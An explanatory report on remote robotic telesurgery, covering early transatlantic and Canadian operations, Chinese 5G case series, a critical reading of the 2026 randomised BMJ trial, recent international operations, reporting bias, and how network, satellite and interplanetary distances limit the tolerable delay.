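After the transatlantic operation, one surgeon predicted in Relias Media's *With robotics, space is the limit for outpatient surgery in the future* that typical hospitals would have remote surgery technology within three to five years. Gagner guessed that costs might take 20 years to fall far enough, which proved much more accurate. In *Opportunities and Barriers to Rural Telerobotic Surgical Health Care in 2021*, Hansen, Saour and colleagues (2022) could still cite only isolated demonstrations and one small series of patients.

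The usual explanation is the cost and quality of the lines, though these were evidently not the obstacle where good fibre already ran to a hospital. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* calls poor communication technology the decisive factor, and contrasts the expensive transatlantic line with a special government network in Canada. But Anvari and colleagues describe the Canadian network as commercially available, and thought they could extend it to other rural sites at relatively little expense.

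In 2008, surgeons in Denver and Cincinnati used a da Vinci robot to remove four kidneys from anaesthetised pigs in California. George and colleagues report a round-trip delay of 450 milliseconds from Denver and 900 from Cincinnati, where lost data also degraded the picture. Both delays were far longer than the delay in the 2001 transatlantic operation. Even within the United States, a team without a reserved line could not rely on having a usable connection.

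The lack of a suitable robot explains more. ZEUS could work at a distance, but the first da Vinci could not, because a cable connected its arms directly to the console. The merger eliminated the only commercial robot that surgeons had used for long-distance operations of this kind, and the remaining robot had no remote mode. The pig operations of 2008 show that engineers could add one, so its absence was more a product decision than a technical limit. Intuitive had a fast-growing market among surgeons who wanted to sit in the same room as their patients. When Intuitive demonstrated telesurgery in 2025, MedTech Dive noted that neither American nor European regulators had cleared the software.

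Liability worried people from the start. According to Brower, the American regulator agreed to the 2001 operation only if the surgeons and patient were French and France took all the responsibility. Marescaux and colleagues asked who would be at fault if a delayed signal injured someone, and called for an international committee to write rules. Twenty years later, participants in Hansen and colleagues' workshop asked almost the same question: "Who is responsible when things go wrong?"

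Yet the Canadians had dealt with liability before they began. The two surgeons, the two hospitals, the telephone company and the two equipment makers signed a contract setting out who was responsible for what. Both surgeons also had permission to operate in North Bay and cover from the same insurer. This was possible because everyone worked in one province. Liability therefore helps to explain why nobody built a service across borders, but not why so few people copied Anvari's service.

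Another obstacle was that telesurgery still required a surgeon in the operating room. The German surgeon Ferdinand Köckerling objected in 2002 that a second surgical team would have to be there in case something failed, and called the idea "unrealistic playing". American sceptics told HealthPlexus that it was safer, more practical and cheaper to fly the surgeon in. These objections only partly applied to North Bay, where McKinley gained experience from working with an expert and patients did not have to travel. But few rural hospitals could afford to spend about $1 million on a robot that still needed a keyhole surgeon at the bedside and so only improved surgery they could already offer.

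### China and the mobile network

By about 2020 two of these conditions had changed. Chinese companies were building surgical robots that could work over a network, and China was installing fibre and 5G across the country. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, carries more data with less delay than earlier generations.

The new teams also started with pigs. In 2020 surgeons in China used 5G to perform four keyhole operations on pigs nearly 3,000 kilometres away, including the removal of a kidney and a bladder. The average delay was 264 milliseconds, and the surgeons reported no complications. Marescaux was unimpressed by 5G when Practical Patient Care asked about it, arguing that without a dedicated line the delay would keep changing, and that the brain copes much worse with a changing delay than with a steady one.

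Operations on people followed quickly. In *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, Ferreira, Sugai and colleagues (2025) searched for reports, published up to June 2024, of telesurgery on the kidneys, adrenal glands, bladder and male reproductive organs. They found 54 patients, 53 of them in China.

| Condition | Patients | Surgeon | Patient | Distance | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
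| Swollen veins in the scrotum | 2 | Nanjing | Kezhou, Xinjiang | 3,800 km | 130 ms |
| Bladder tumour | 1 | Qingdao | Anshun | 2,163 km | 254 ms |
| Adrenal tumours | 15 | Qingdao | Three places in Shandong | 199 km (median) | 31.5 ms |
| Kidney tumours | 29 | Qingdao | Shandong and Gansu | 187 km (median) | 176 ms |
| Various, including prostate and kidney tumours | 6 | Beijing or Sanya | Sanya or Beijing | 3,000 km | 171 ms |

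All 53 operations succeeded without a switch to open surgery or an important complication. Ferreira and colleagues give the typical distance as about 2,580 kilometres, but this is the midpoint across studies rather than patients, so a study of one man counts as much as a study of 29. Forty-four of the 53 Chinese patients were in the two large Qingdao series, where the typical distance was below 200 kilometres, half the distance between Hamilton and North Bay.

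The delays also need to be compared with care. The two large series used the same model of robot, the MicroHand S, at almost the same distance, but the reported delay was 31.5 milliseconds in one and 176 milliseconds in the other. Ferreira and colleagues list both as total latency. The networks can hardly have differed that much, so the first figure is probably a network round trip and the second a full-loop delay.

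The same doubt applies to two prostate operations on men in China in 2024, which Aksakal, Soputro and colleagues (2026) review in *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*. In one, between Beijing and Harbin, the delay was 22 milliseconds over 1,300 kilometres. In the other, three surgeons in Beijing, Hunan and Hainan took turns at the controls, up to 2,600 kilometres apart, and the delay never rose above 45 milliseconds. Aksakal and colleagues label these figures as network round trips, so the fair comparison is with the 78 to 80 milliseconds that the transatlantic network took over a far longer route. Comparing them with the 155 milliseconds of 2001 would overstate the progress.

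The main advance was that the Chinese surgeons, between them, operated on more than twice as many people as Anvari had, with several makes of robot, and did not need a telephone company to lend them a transatlantic cable. But these were case series, in which surgeons describe the patients they chose to treat, without a comparable group who had the operation in the usual way. Ferreira and colleagues judged that neither of the two large series reported its outcomes or follow-up clearly. Only a later randomised trial compared remote surgery directly with local surgery.

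Ferreira and colleagues also do not list who was at the bedside. All of these robots need a bedside team, and for a remote hospital, who is on that team matters as much as the delay.

### Rome to Beijing, 2024

In 2024 Zhang Xu, director of urology at the Chinese army's General Hospital, used a console in Rome to remove the cancerous prostate of a man in Beijing. The signals travelled some 8,000 kilometres over fibre-optic lines and a 5G network. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese doctor performs telesurgery first with Rome-Beijing procedure* called it the first live prostate removal by remote robot between continents.

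In 2001, European surgeons went to New York and used an American robot to operate on a patient in France. In the later operation, a Chinese surgeon went to Europe to operate on a patient in China. Neither patient lacked a surgeon, because in both cases the specialist normally worked in the patient's country and had travelled abroad to make the operation remote.

The Rome operation is weaker medical evidence than the 2001 operation. The newspaper relied on a report from the Chinese army's official news site and didn't give the delay or say who was on the bedside team. Aksakal and colleagues, who searched the medical literature a year later, list a 6,935-kilometre operation between Shanghai and Kuwait City as the longest-distance prostate removal, so they evidently found no clinical study of the Rome case that met their criteria. Marescaux and colleagues published the delay, the data losses,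 the work done at each end and the patient's recovery within seven months of the 2001 operation.

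## How good is the evidence that distance does not harm patients?

None of the remote operations between 2001 and 2024 described so far had a comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the patients would have done better with the surgeon in the room. In January 2026 *The BMJ* published the first trial that randomly assigned patients to remote or local surgery. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that remote operations succeeded about as often as local ones. This is the best evidence available, but the trial was small and every remote patient had a surgeon and a spare console close by.

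### The Chinese trial

Wang and colleagues enrolled 72 patients at five hospitals, in Beijing, Urumqi, Harbin, Hangzhou and Hefei. Forty had prostate cancer and needed the whole prostate removed. The other 32 had a kidney tumour that surgeons could cut out while leaving the rest of the kidney in place (a partial nephrectomy). A computer program assigned half of each group to remote surgery and the rest to ordinary robotic surgery with the surgeon on site.

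Both groups had the same robot, the four-armed MP1000 from the Shenzhen company Edge Medical. The trial's main strength is that the surgeon's location was the only planned difference between the groups. Surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in the other four cities, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing, over distances of about 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres. The signals travelled on dedicated lines, with a network round trip of 20 to 48 milliseconds.

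The researchers counted an operation as a success if it met four conditions:

- The surgeons followed the planned steps.
- They caused no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or a neighbouring organ.
- They did not have to change method, for example from robotic to open surgery.
- They did not have to postpone the operation because the robot had broken down.

A remote operation also counted as a failure if the distant surgeon had to hand over to the local one. The local surgeon could take control of the robot from a backup console in the patient's operating room and finish the operation.

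Nobody needed it. The operation succeeded for all 32 patients who had remote surgery and for 30 of the 31 who had local surgery. The one failure happened before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, because a piece of equipment had crushed one of the robot's cables. The manufacturer took two days to replace the cable, and the patient had a successful operation the day after.

| | Remote surgery | Local surgery |
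|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 36 | 36 |
| Patients operated on | 32 | 31 |
| Successful operations | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Median hospital stay after surgery | 6 days | 5.5 days |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 1 patient | 5 patients |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |
| Surgeon's workload score (median) | 29 | 48 |

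The serious complication was a heart attack, which the researchers did not think the surgery had directly caused. No patient died, needed a second operation or had to return to hospital.

Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue suggest that the surgeon left some of the tumour behind. All six cases were in prostate patients, one among the 17 who had remote surgery and five among the 16 who had local surgery. Distance can hardly make a surgeon more thorough, and with so few patients the difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ask for more research before anyone relies on it.

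The adjusted difference in operating time is also smaller than the published 13.67 minutes. Its interval runs from 25 minutes shorter to 30 minutes longer, and the middle of that interval is only about 2 minutes longer. The 13.67 appears to be a standard error printed in the wrong column. The same mistake would explain why the printed difference in surgeons' workload lies outside its own interval.

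### What "non-inferior" means

When a small trial finds no difference between two treatments, it may have had too few patients to detect one. A non-inferiority trial instead requires evidence that the new treatment is not unacceptably worse. Before the trial starts, the researchers set a margin, which is how much worse the new treatment may be and still be acceptable. The new treatment passes only if the results make a loss bigger than the margin very unlikely.

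Wang and colleagues set the margin at 10 percentage points. They expected 98% of local operations to succeed, and at that rate remote surgery would have to succeed at least 88% of the time.

They estimated that remote surgery's chance of success was 0.02 higher. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −0.03 and 0.15 (the 95% credible interval). Remote surgery passed because even the lower end of that range is above −0.1. Under the model, the probability that it was non-inferior was 99%.

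This does not mean that the two are equally good or that remote surgery is better. Wang and colleagues did not test for superiority.

The choice of margin is open to argument. The researchers and an engineer agreed on it after discussion because no earlier randomised trial provided one. They looked at reports on the da Vinci from different periods of its development, with success rates from 79.2% to 96.5%, and expected most failures of remote surgery to be handovers to the local surgeon. But the definition of success counts a handover and an injury to a large blood vessel equally as failures, even though ten extra handovers in every 100 operations might be tolerable if a skilled surgeon is ready at the other console, while ten extra injuries would not be.

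### Thirty-two patients

A run of 32 successes does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If one remote operation in 11 failed, about one in 20 runs of 32 would still have no failures. If distance caused a catastrophe in one operation in 100, almost three in four trials of this size would include none.

The statistical model makes the result look more precise than the data justify. For the 63 patients who had surgery, Wang and colleagues give an interval from −0.001 to 0.03, which is very narrow for a comparison with only one failure. Newcombe's method, a standard alternative, gives a lower end of about −0.08 for the same patients, so remote surgery still passes, but only narrowly.

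The paper's headline figures are 36 successes out of 36 for remote surgery and 34 out of 36 for local surgery. These figures include nine people who withdrew, four from the remote group and five from the local group. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the results these people would have had, based on their group, surgeon, hospital and type of operation. The researchers observed only one of the two failures in the local group, and the other comes from the model.

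Filling in missing results is normal practice, and leaving people out can be worse. But nine filled-in results are a lot in a trial with only one real failure. If all four people who left the remote group had had failed operations, and all five who left the local group had done well, the success rates would have been 89% for remote surgery and 97% for local surgery. The trial could not then have ruled out a 10-point drop in the success rate with remote surgery. That is an extreme assumption. Most of the nine left because they did not trust Chinese-made robots or telesurgery, and most of those had surgery with a da Vinci instead, so there is no particular reason to think they would have done badly.

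### Who judged, who operated and who took part

The patients, the staff who followed them up and the pathologists who examined the tissue did not know which kind of surgery each patient had had. The surgical team, which did know, decided whether each operation had been a success.

Surgeons rated remote operations as much less taxing than local ones, 29 against 48 on a 100-point workload scale. It is hard to see why operating on someone 1,000 kilometres away would be easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that knowing which operation they were doing may have influenced the surgeons' scores. Enthusiasm for remote surgery could in principle affect judgements about success too, but probably less, because a handover or a postponement either happens or doesn't, and the team kept video recordings that others can check.

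Some of the trial's authors also had a stake in its outcome. Chinese public research funds paid for the trial, but its authors included Edge Medical employees and Zhang Xu, the surgeon in the Rome operation of 2024. According to 李 (2026), in the China Science Daily newspaper article *医生在武汉、患者在雅典，跨洲际隔空手术取得成功*, Zhang's team had spent more than ten years developing the technology with Chinese companies.

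The conditions were also unusually good. Each surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. Engineers inspected the lines beforehand, a monitoring team watched the connection during surgery, and surgeons held a remote consultation before each operation. The researchers screened 381 people to find 72 participants, and excluded anyone who was over 80, had a body mass index above 30 or had severe heart disease. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, an earlier study that required the same surgical experience, had 18 patients and no comparison group. In that study too, a local surgeon could take over the robot at once.

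Follow-up ended six weeks after surgery, which is long enough to notice an infection or a leak. But continence and sexual function can keep recovering for a year or more after prostate removal, and cancer can return much later.

The trial suggests that distance does not make an operation much less likely to go to plan when expert surgeons treat carefully chosen patients over excellent connections, with another surgeon ready to step in. It was not designed to test remote surgery in hospitals without that second surgeon. A third of the remote patients were in Beijing, which has some of China's best hospitals, and their surgeons were in the provinces.

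### What outside surgeons made of it

Naeem Soomro, a professor of urology and council member of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, called telesurgery exciting but urged caution before wider use. He said in The Independent's *How robots are allowing surgeons to safely perform common operations* that the risks to patients were "not yet fully understood", and that the findings did not show that telesurgery was as safe and effective as standard robotic surgery in routine practice. The article's opening line, that surgeons "can safely perform" two common operations from up to 1,700 miles away, goes further than the trial's findings.

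Wang and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a full evaluation would have to cover long-term results, cost, training and patients' experience, none of which their trial could assess. They add that many of their participants had come from outside the region, so the trial didn't show whether telesurgery saves patients a journey. They defend the narrow scope on ethical grounds, arguing that researchers need evidence that remote surgery is about as reliable as local surgery before they can justify a larger trial of its benefits. That order is reasonable, but the larger trial still has to be done.

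In an editorial published with the trial, British researchers called for standard ways of evaluating telesurgery and for patients to be more involved, according to BMJ Group's *Telesurgery as reliable as standard robotic surgery for some urological procedures*. At present, one team may report the network delay, another the surgeon's impressions and a third only that the patient was discharged, which makes their results very difficult to combine.

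### Remote operations in 2025 and 2026

Surgeons outside China have also begun to operate on people remotely, mostly with Chinese robots.

| Date | Surgeon | Patient | Distance | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From June 2025 | Orlando area, Florida | Luanda, Angola | about 11,000 km | Prostate surgery, about 10 patients |
| February to March 2026 | São Paulo | São Paulo | 5 km | Five operations in four specialties |
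| Reported June 2026 | London | Gibraltar | 2,400 km | Prostate surgery |
| 25 October 2026 | Celebration, Florida | Minneola, Florida | 56 km | Prostate removal |
| 20 November 2026 | Wuhan | Athens | over 8,000 km | Not specified |
| November 2026 | Wuhan | Nagqu, Tibet | about 3,000 km | Kidney removal |

Vipul Patel, a urologist at the hospital group AdventHealth, performed the American operations. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Leads Groundbreaking Prostatectomy on Patient 7,000 Miles Away* (2025) describes how he removed the prostate of a 67-year-old man in Angola from a console in Florida in June 2025. In AdventHealth's announcement, Starinsky called it the longest-distance telesurgery ever completed. Further operations between Orlando and Luanda followed. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) gives the total as 10, and ABC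 News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) gives it as "nearly one dozen".

On 25 October 2026 Patel operated between two hospitals in the United States for the first time. The patient, a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer, was in Minneola, Florida, 35 miles from Patel's console in Celebration. Another surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, was in the operating room with a full team. The patient could have driven to Patel in about an hour, so the operation was meant to test the system. WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026) reports AdventHealth's statement that this was one case in a continuing study, and that the US regulator, the FDA, had allowed the study but had not approved the robot for telesurgery.

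The study cannot show whether distance harms patients, because it has no local group for comparison. Its registry entry, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, lists 10 patients, all of whom have remote surgery. The main outcomes are whether the connection's round trip stays below 200 milliseconds and whether the line carries enough data, with a goal of 100 megabits per second. Complications are a secondary outcome, which investigators will record from the start of the operation to its end, according to the entry. That would exclude most problems after prostate surgery, such as infections and leaks, unless the researchers also report them separately.

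The registry entry dates from August 2025 and may be out of date. The Florida operation brought the number of patients to about 11, more than the 10 the entry allows for. The eligibility rules in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Exploring the Potential of Robotic Telesurgery in Remote Settings* also describe patients who do not normally have access to robotic surgery. That description fits Luanda much better than a Florida hospital in the same group as Patel's. AdventHealth says it is now also studying cybersecurity and equipment failure. The registry lists September 2028 for the main results and July 2033 for the end of the study.

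The Gibraltar operation came closer to the purpose of telesurgery. Gibraltar has only one hospital, and patients with complex illnesses usually have to travel to Britain. *Kirurg opererade patient 2 400 kilometer bort* (Karlgren, 2026) reports that Paul Buxton, a 62-year-old with prostate cancer, had expected to join a British waiting list. Instead, Prokar Dasgupta operated on him from the London Clinic over fibre-optic cables, with a 5G connection as a backup. This operation, too, was part of a study. The Chinese robot has the CE mark, which allows its sale throughout the European Union, according to Digi.no's *Kirurg opererte pasient 240 mil unna* (2026).

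The Wuhan operations were demonstrations at a congress of Chinese urologists. 李 and 田 (2026) write in *学术会议现场，国产手术机器人完成跨洲际远程手术* that specialists from India, Greece, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and Russia used Chinese robots there to operate on patients on other continents. Some of these patients were in the surgeons' own countries, as in the Rome operation. They report that every operation succeeded, but do not say how many patients there were, whether any had complications or who was at the bedside. The organisers of a live demonstration have strong reasons to choose straightforward patients and make sure that nothing goes wrong, especially in front of specialists from more than 40 countries.

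Zhang told 李 that several Chinese hospitals now routinely work together this way. If so, they must have treated many more patients than medical journals have reported. A complete count of those patients, including the failures, would be better evidence about safety than another record distance.

### The operations that did not go to plan

*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the recent reports, but it describes only five patients. Surgeons in São Paulo operated on patients in another hospital 5 kilometres away, using the hospitals' existing wired network instead of a special line. They removed a prostate, a fatty tumour in the throat, part of a lung, a womb and a growth in the chest.

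Near the end of the prostate operation, a cable at the patient's hospital came loose. The connection between the hospitals kept working, but the console could no longer control the robot. The surgeon at the bedside took over and finished about the last 10 minutes without difficulty, and the patient went home the next day. During the removal of the womb, the power failed briefly in the patient's hospital, but a backup supply kept the robot and the network running. The patient with the throat tumour had swelling and pain and stayed an extra day.

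One handover in five operations is a failure rate of 20%, but with so few patients the true rate could be below 1% or above 70%. The cause matters more than the percentage. A cable in the patient's operating room also caused the only failure in the Chinese trial, where it affected a local patient. A plug beside the operating table can cut off control of the robot even when engineers have reserved two lines across a continent. Artifon and colleagues recommend that hospitals check and duplicate this local equipment as carefully as the network. They also insist on a bedside surgeon who can finish the operation alone.

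Most other reports describe no such incidents. Artifon and colleagues cite 11 intercontinental operations, at distances of up to 7,000 kilometres, with no clinical or technical problems, and 10 remote stomach bypasses with no complications. They also cite a controlled study of gallbladder removal over 5G, in which 20 patients had remote surgery and 20 had local surgery. The results were similar to those of ordinary robotic surgery.

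There was one handover in 48 remote operations, counting 32 in the Chinese trial, five in São Paulo and 11 between continents. From those numbers alone, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about one in nine. Even that range assumes that the 48 are typical of all remote operations, which is doubtful.

### Why successes are easier to find

A surgeon who operates across an ocean for the first time will want to publish the case, and the hospital and the robot's maker will want to publicise it. There is much less to announce if the link fails and the local surgeon finishes the operation, even though the patient may be well. If ten hospitals each tried one remote operation, one had to hand over to the local team, and only the nine successes were published, a reader would find no failures.

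Aksakal and colleagues reviewed remote treatment of prostate cancer up to June 2025 and found six reports covering seven patients. There were no technical failures or complications. In one operation the delay briefly reached 464 milliseconds without interrupting the surgeon. The reviewers rated four of the six reports as having a low risk of bias, but they used a checklist for assessing whether a report clearly describes the patient, the operation and the outcome, not whether the same surgeons had other patients they never wrote about.

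Reports that cover every consecutive patient are more trustworthy, and they tend to include more problems. Anvari's 21 patients in Canada included one whose signal faltered and one whose operation the local surgeon had to finish, and the five in São Paulo included one handover. The Chinese trial is an exception. Its researchers registered it in advance and accounted for everyone they enrolled, and none of the 32 remote operations failed. Selective reporting therefore cannot fully explain telesurgery's good record, but it does make isolated success stories almost worthless as a measure of risk.

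The same patients may also appear in more than one paper. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes two chest operations in a middle-income country, with no interruptions, no handovers and a delay of at most 12 milliseconds. One removed part of the upper left lung. The São Paulo series also contains two chest operations, one on the upper left lung, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. If these are the same two patients, which seems likely, adding the papers' results together would count two successes twice and the handover only once.

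The patients' locations also limit what the successes can show. In the telesurgery between Shanghai and Kuwait, the surgeon sat at the headquarters of the robot's maker in Shanghai. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports that the Kuwaiti hospital had performed more than 2,000 robotic urological operations, and that the local surgeon had the same kind of specialist training as the remote surgeon. A lost connection is an inconvenience with a team like that in the room, but it might be a disaster in a small clinic, and no series has yet measured how patients there would fare.

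A planned study at the Gemelli hospital in Rome takes a more cautious approach. The remote surgeon will perform only steps that the team has chosen in advance, according to Tundra Space's *Implementation Of A Telesurgery Program At A Referral Center For Robotic Surgery*. This should limit the harm from a failed link, and it could show which parts of an operation are most impaired by distance. But it is another single-centre pilot study, and it had not begun recruiting patients when the entry appeared.

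### Robots designed for surgery

All these operations used purpose-built surgical robots, so the results do not apply to a humanoid. The Chinese trial used the MP1000. The surgeons in Florida and São Paulo used the Toumai, made by the Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot, which also supplied the robot for Gibraltar.

Wang and colleagues could study the effect of distance alone because their robot, the MP1000, already worked. They cite an earlier randomised trial of it in partial kidney removal, with the surgeon on site. In their own trial, they used the local group to measure how often operations with the robot succeed without the added distance.

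Nobody has a good baseline of local operations for a humanoid. Surgie has operated on only two pigs, a person applied the clips both times, and the team had to stop repeatedly to recalibrate or reposition the robot. Under the Chinese trial's rules, a remote operation would count as a failure if the local team had to finish it for any of these reasons, even if the connection was perfect. A remote trial with today's humanoid would mostly measure the robot's own problems, and without a baseline researchers couldn't tell how much distance added to them.

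## How much delay does distance add, and how much can a surgeon work with?

Distance sets a minimum delay, which can be calculated because no signal travels faster than light. The rest of the delay comes from cameras, computers and motors, which engineers can improve. The total delay a surgeon can work with is harder to determine, and experimenters' estimates range from 100 to 700 milliseconds.

### The physical minimum in a cable

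Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in optical fibre. A command takes half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre, and the picture takes another half to come back. Each 100 kilometres therefore adds at least 1 millisecond to the network round trip.

Real networks are slower than the physical minimum. In the randomised Chinese trial, Wang and colleagues measured an average delay of 20.1 milliseconds over the 1,000 kilometres between Beijing and Hefei, where the minimum is 10, and 47.5 over the 2,800 kilometres between Beijing and Urumqi, where the minimum is 28. The delay grew by about 1.5 milliseconds per 100 kilometres. If that growth is linear, about 5 milliseconds of the delay don't depend on distance.

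Delay also depends on the route. Harbin and Hangzhou are almost equally far from Beijing, at 1,250 to 1,300 kilometres, but the round trip took 22.8 milliseconds on one line and 30.6 on the other. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* (Chia, Suda and colleagues, 2024) compared four routes between Singapore and a hospital in Toyoake, Japan, before surgeons removed part of the stomach from three pigs. Two routes took 77 milliseconds, one through Hong Kong took 94 and one through Guam took 102.

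| Route | Distance one way | Minimum round trip | Measured round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Hefei | 1,000 km | 10 ms | 20.1 ms |
| Beijing–Urumqi | 2,800 km | 28 ms | 47.5 ms |
| Singapore–Toyoake | 5,000 km (straight line) | 50 ms | 77 to 102 ms |
| New York–Strasbourg, 2001 | 7,000 km (cable) | 70 ms | 78 to 80 ms |
| Shanghai–Kuwait City | 14,000 km (cable) | 140 ms | 164 ms |

The delay on the transatlantic network of 2001 was already within 10 milliseconds of the minimum for its cable. Better network equipment since then could have saved at most those 10 milliseconds on that route, so any large reduction in the full-loop delay has to come from the machines at each end.

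A more direct cable can still reduce the delay. Shanghai and Kuwait City are about 7,000 kilometres apart, but *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives the signal's round trip as 28,000 kilometres, about twice the straight-line distance there and back.

Sun Yat-sen University reported an average latency of 125 milliseconds for an operation on a patient in Beijing from a console in Hamburg, over a communication distance of about 12,000 kilometres. If that is the distance one way, the same arithmetic shows that light needed 120 of those milliseconds to travel there and back. The remaining 5 are too few for a camera, a video encoder and a robot, so the figure must cover only the network round trip.

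### Satellites, the Moon and Mars

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, but satellites can make the path much longer. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, at a height of about 36,000 kilometres. The surgeon's command goes up to the satellite and down to the robot, and the picture returns the same way. Those four legs total about 144,000 kilometres and take about 480 milliseconds.

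Low-orbit satellites such as SpaceX's Starlink fly at about 550 kilometres, so the four legs take only 7 milliseconds if the satellite is overhead. Each satellite soon moves out of position, so the connection has to switch to another every few minutes.

| Link | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|
| Low-orbit satellite | about 7 ms, plus any distance on the ground |
| Geostationary satellite | about 480 ms |
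| Space station through a relay satellite | about 480 ms |
| Moon | about 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | about 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | about 45 minutes |

A signal to the International Space Station takes about as long as one between two cities that share a geostationary satellite, even though the station is only about 400 kilometres up. A direct signal could make the round trip in less than 3 milliseconds, but the station circles the Earth every hour and a half and stays in range of a ground antenna for no more than about ten minutes at a time, which is far too short for an operation. NASA therefore keeps in contact through relay satellites in geostationary orbit. The signal climbs 36,000 kilometres to a relay and then travels most of the way back down to the station.

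A surgeon on Earth operating on a patient on the Moon would see the instrument respond more than two and a half seconds after moving their hand. On Mars, direct control would be impossible. If a vessel started to bleed, the surgeon would see it at least 3 minutes later, and the first command to stop the bleeding would arrive at least 6 minutes after it began.

Measured satellite delays are longer than these minimums. KeAi's *Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy* (2025), a publisher's summary of a study of two patients, reports a delay of 632 milliseconds between Lhasa and Beijing. For satellites in low orbit, the gap is fewer milliseconds but a much larger proportion of the minimum. Ueda, Kanno and Sato (2025), in *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink*, measured an average delay of about 130 milliseconds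 between two Japanese cities 1,000 kilometres apart. Travel at the speed of light accounts for less than 20 milliseconds of that. The team attributes the extra delay to torrential rain that day and to the server that encrypted the connection.

### What video, jitter and lost data add

Over short distances, the network accounts for little of the delay. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a network round trip of 4 milliseconds between two hospitals 150 kilometres apart. The picture took 92 milliseconds to get from the camera to the surgeon's screen, including 29 for the camera and monitor and 61 for compressing and decompressing the video.

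Surgeons could avoid the compression delay by sending uncompressed video, but few connections have enough bandwidth for it. Stronger compression lets the video fit on an ordinary connection but usually takes longer. Newer equipment has improved this trade-off. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* reports that, in operations on patients, coding the video took 20 milliseconds and displaying it took 21, together about as long as the 38-millisecond network round trip.

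A line with too little capacity doesn't necessarily add delay. In *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, 13 surgical residents stitched remotely while researchers cut the capacity from 1 gigabit to 3 megabits per second, below the 5.2 megabits per second the robot sent on average. The video delay stayed at 92 milliseconds because the encoder reduced the picture quality instead. In the earlier Japanese experiment, some surgeons found the picture hard to see at 5 megabits per second.

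Networks send data in small packets, and the variation in their travel time is called jitter. Software can smooth it out by holding early packets until the late ones arrive, but this adds delay. Jitter is tiny on a dedicated line, averaging 0.39 milliseconds during the operations on the Chinese patients, and much larger on connections that many customers share.

Some packets never arrive. The receiving computer can request a lost packet again, which adds at least one round trip of delay, or go on without it and show a damaged picture. Over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, a resend adds some 20 milliseconds, which the surgeon will hardly notice. Through a geostationary satellite it adds half a second, by which time the picture is out of date.

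### The strictest limit: 100 milliseconds

Most early experiments on delay used stationary targets, but organs move with every breath. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues therefore put their test boards on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022). The 34 participants were medical students and junior doctors, surgeons who had done keyhole but not robotic operations, and five senior robotic surgeons. They used a prototype surgical robot to put instruments into numbered holes, pass a rope from hand to hand, and move sticks and rings, at delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds.

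Participants slowed down as the delay grew. The ring task, the hardest, took 40.7 seconds without delay, 47.0 at 70 milliseconds, 51.2 at 100 and 58.7 at 150. The instruments also travelled farther, because participants overshot and had to come back. Mistakes increased less, until they rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Nankaku and colleagues think that participants avoided mistakes by taking more time.

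The team recommended a limit of 100 milliseconds because results differed statistically between delays of 100 and 150 milliseconds, but not between 70 and 100. Also, in three of the four tasks, surgeons using a robot with a 100-millisecond delay were about as fast as keyhole surgeons with no delay, but at 150 milliseconds they were slower in all four.

The first reason is weak. In the ring task, participants took 0.9 seconds longer for each additional 10 milliseconds of delay between 0 and 70 milliseconds, 1.4 seconds longer between 70 and 100, and 1.5 seconds longer between 100 and 150. Times therefore rose with delay below 100 milliseconds as well as above it. The step from 70 to 100 was the smallest increase in delay, so its effect was the hardest to detect.

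The second reason is better, because a rural patient may have to choose between a distant expert and a less experienced surgeon nearby. But the keyhole surgeons had only about two hours of training on a robot simulator. They might have been faster with their usual instruments, which would make the limit for the distant expert lower still. Each participant also worked through the delays from shortest to longest, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the long delays, or tiredness may have exaggerated it.

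### Higher limits from simulators, satellites and pigs

Other researchers used the dV-Trainer, a simulator on which surgeons practise da Vinci exercises with virtual objects. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* (Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues, 2022) reviews two such studies, one with 16 students at delays of up to 1,000 milliseconds and the other with 37 surgeons. Chia and colleagues take the needle-driving exercises as evidence that surgery is feasible at delays below 200 milliseconds, and add that participants failed to finish tasks beyond 800. *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* (Asif, Javaid and colleagues, 2026), a letter based partly on the same two studies, describes 300 milliseconds as mostly workable and puts the steep loss of precision above 500 or 700.

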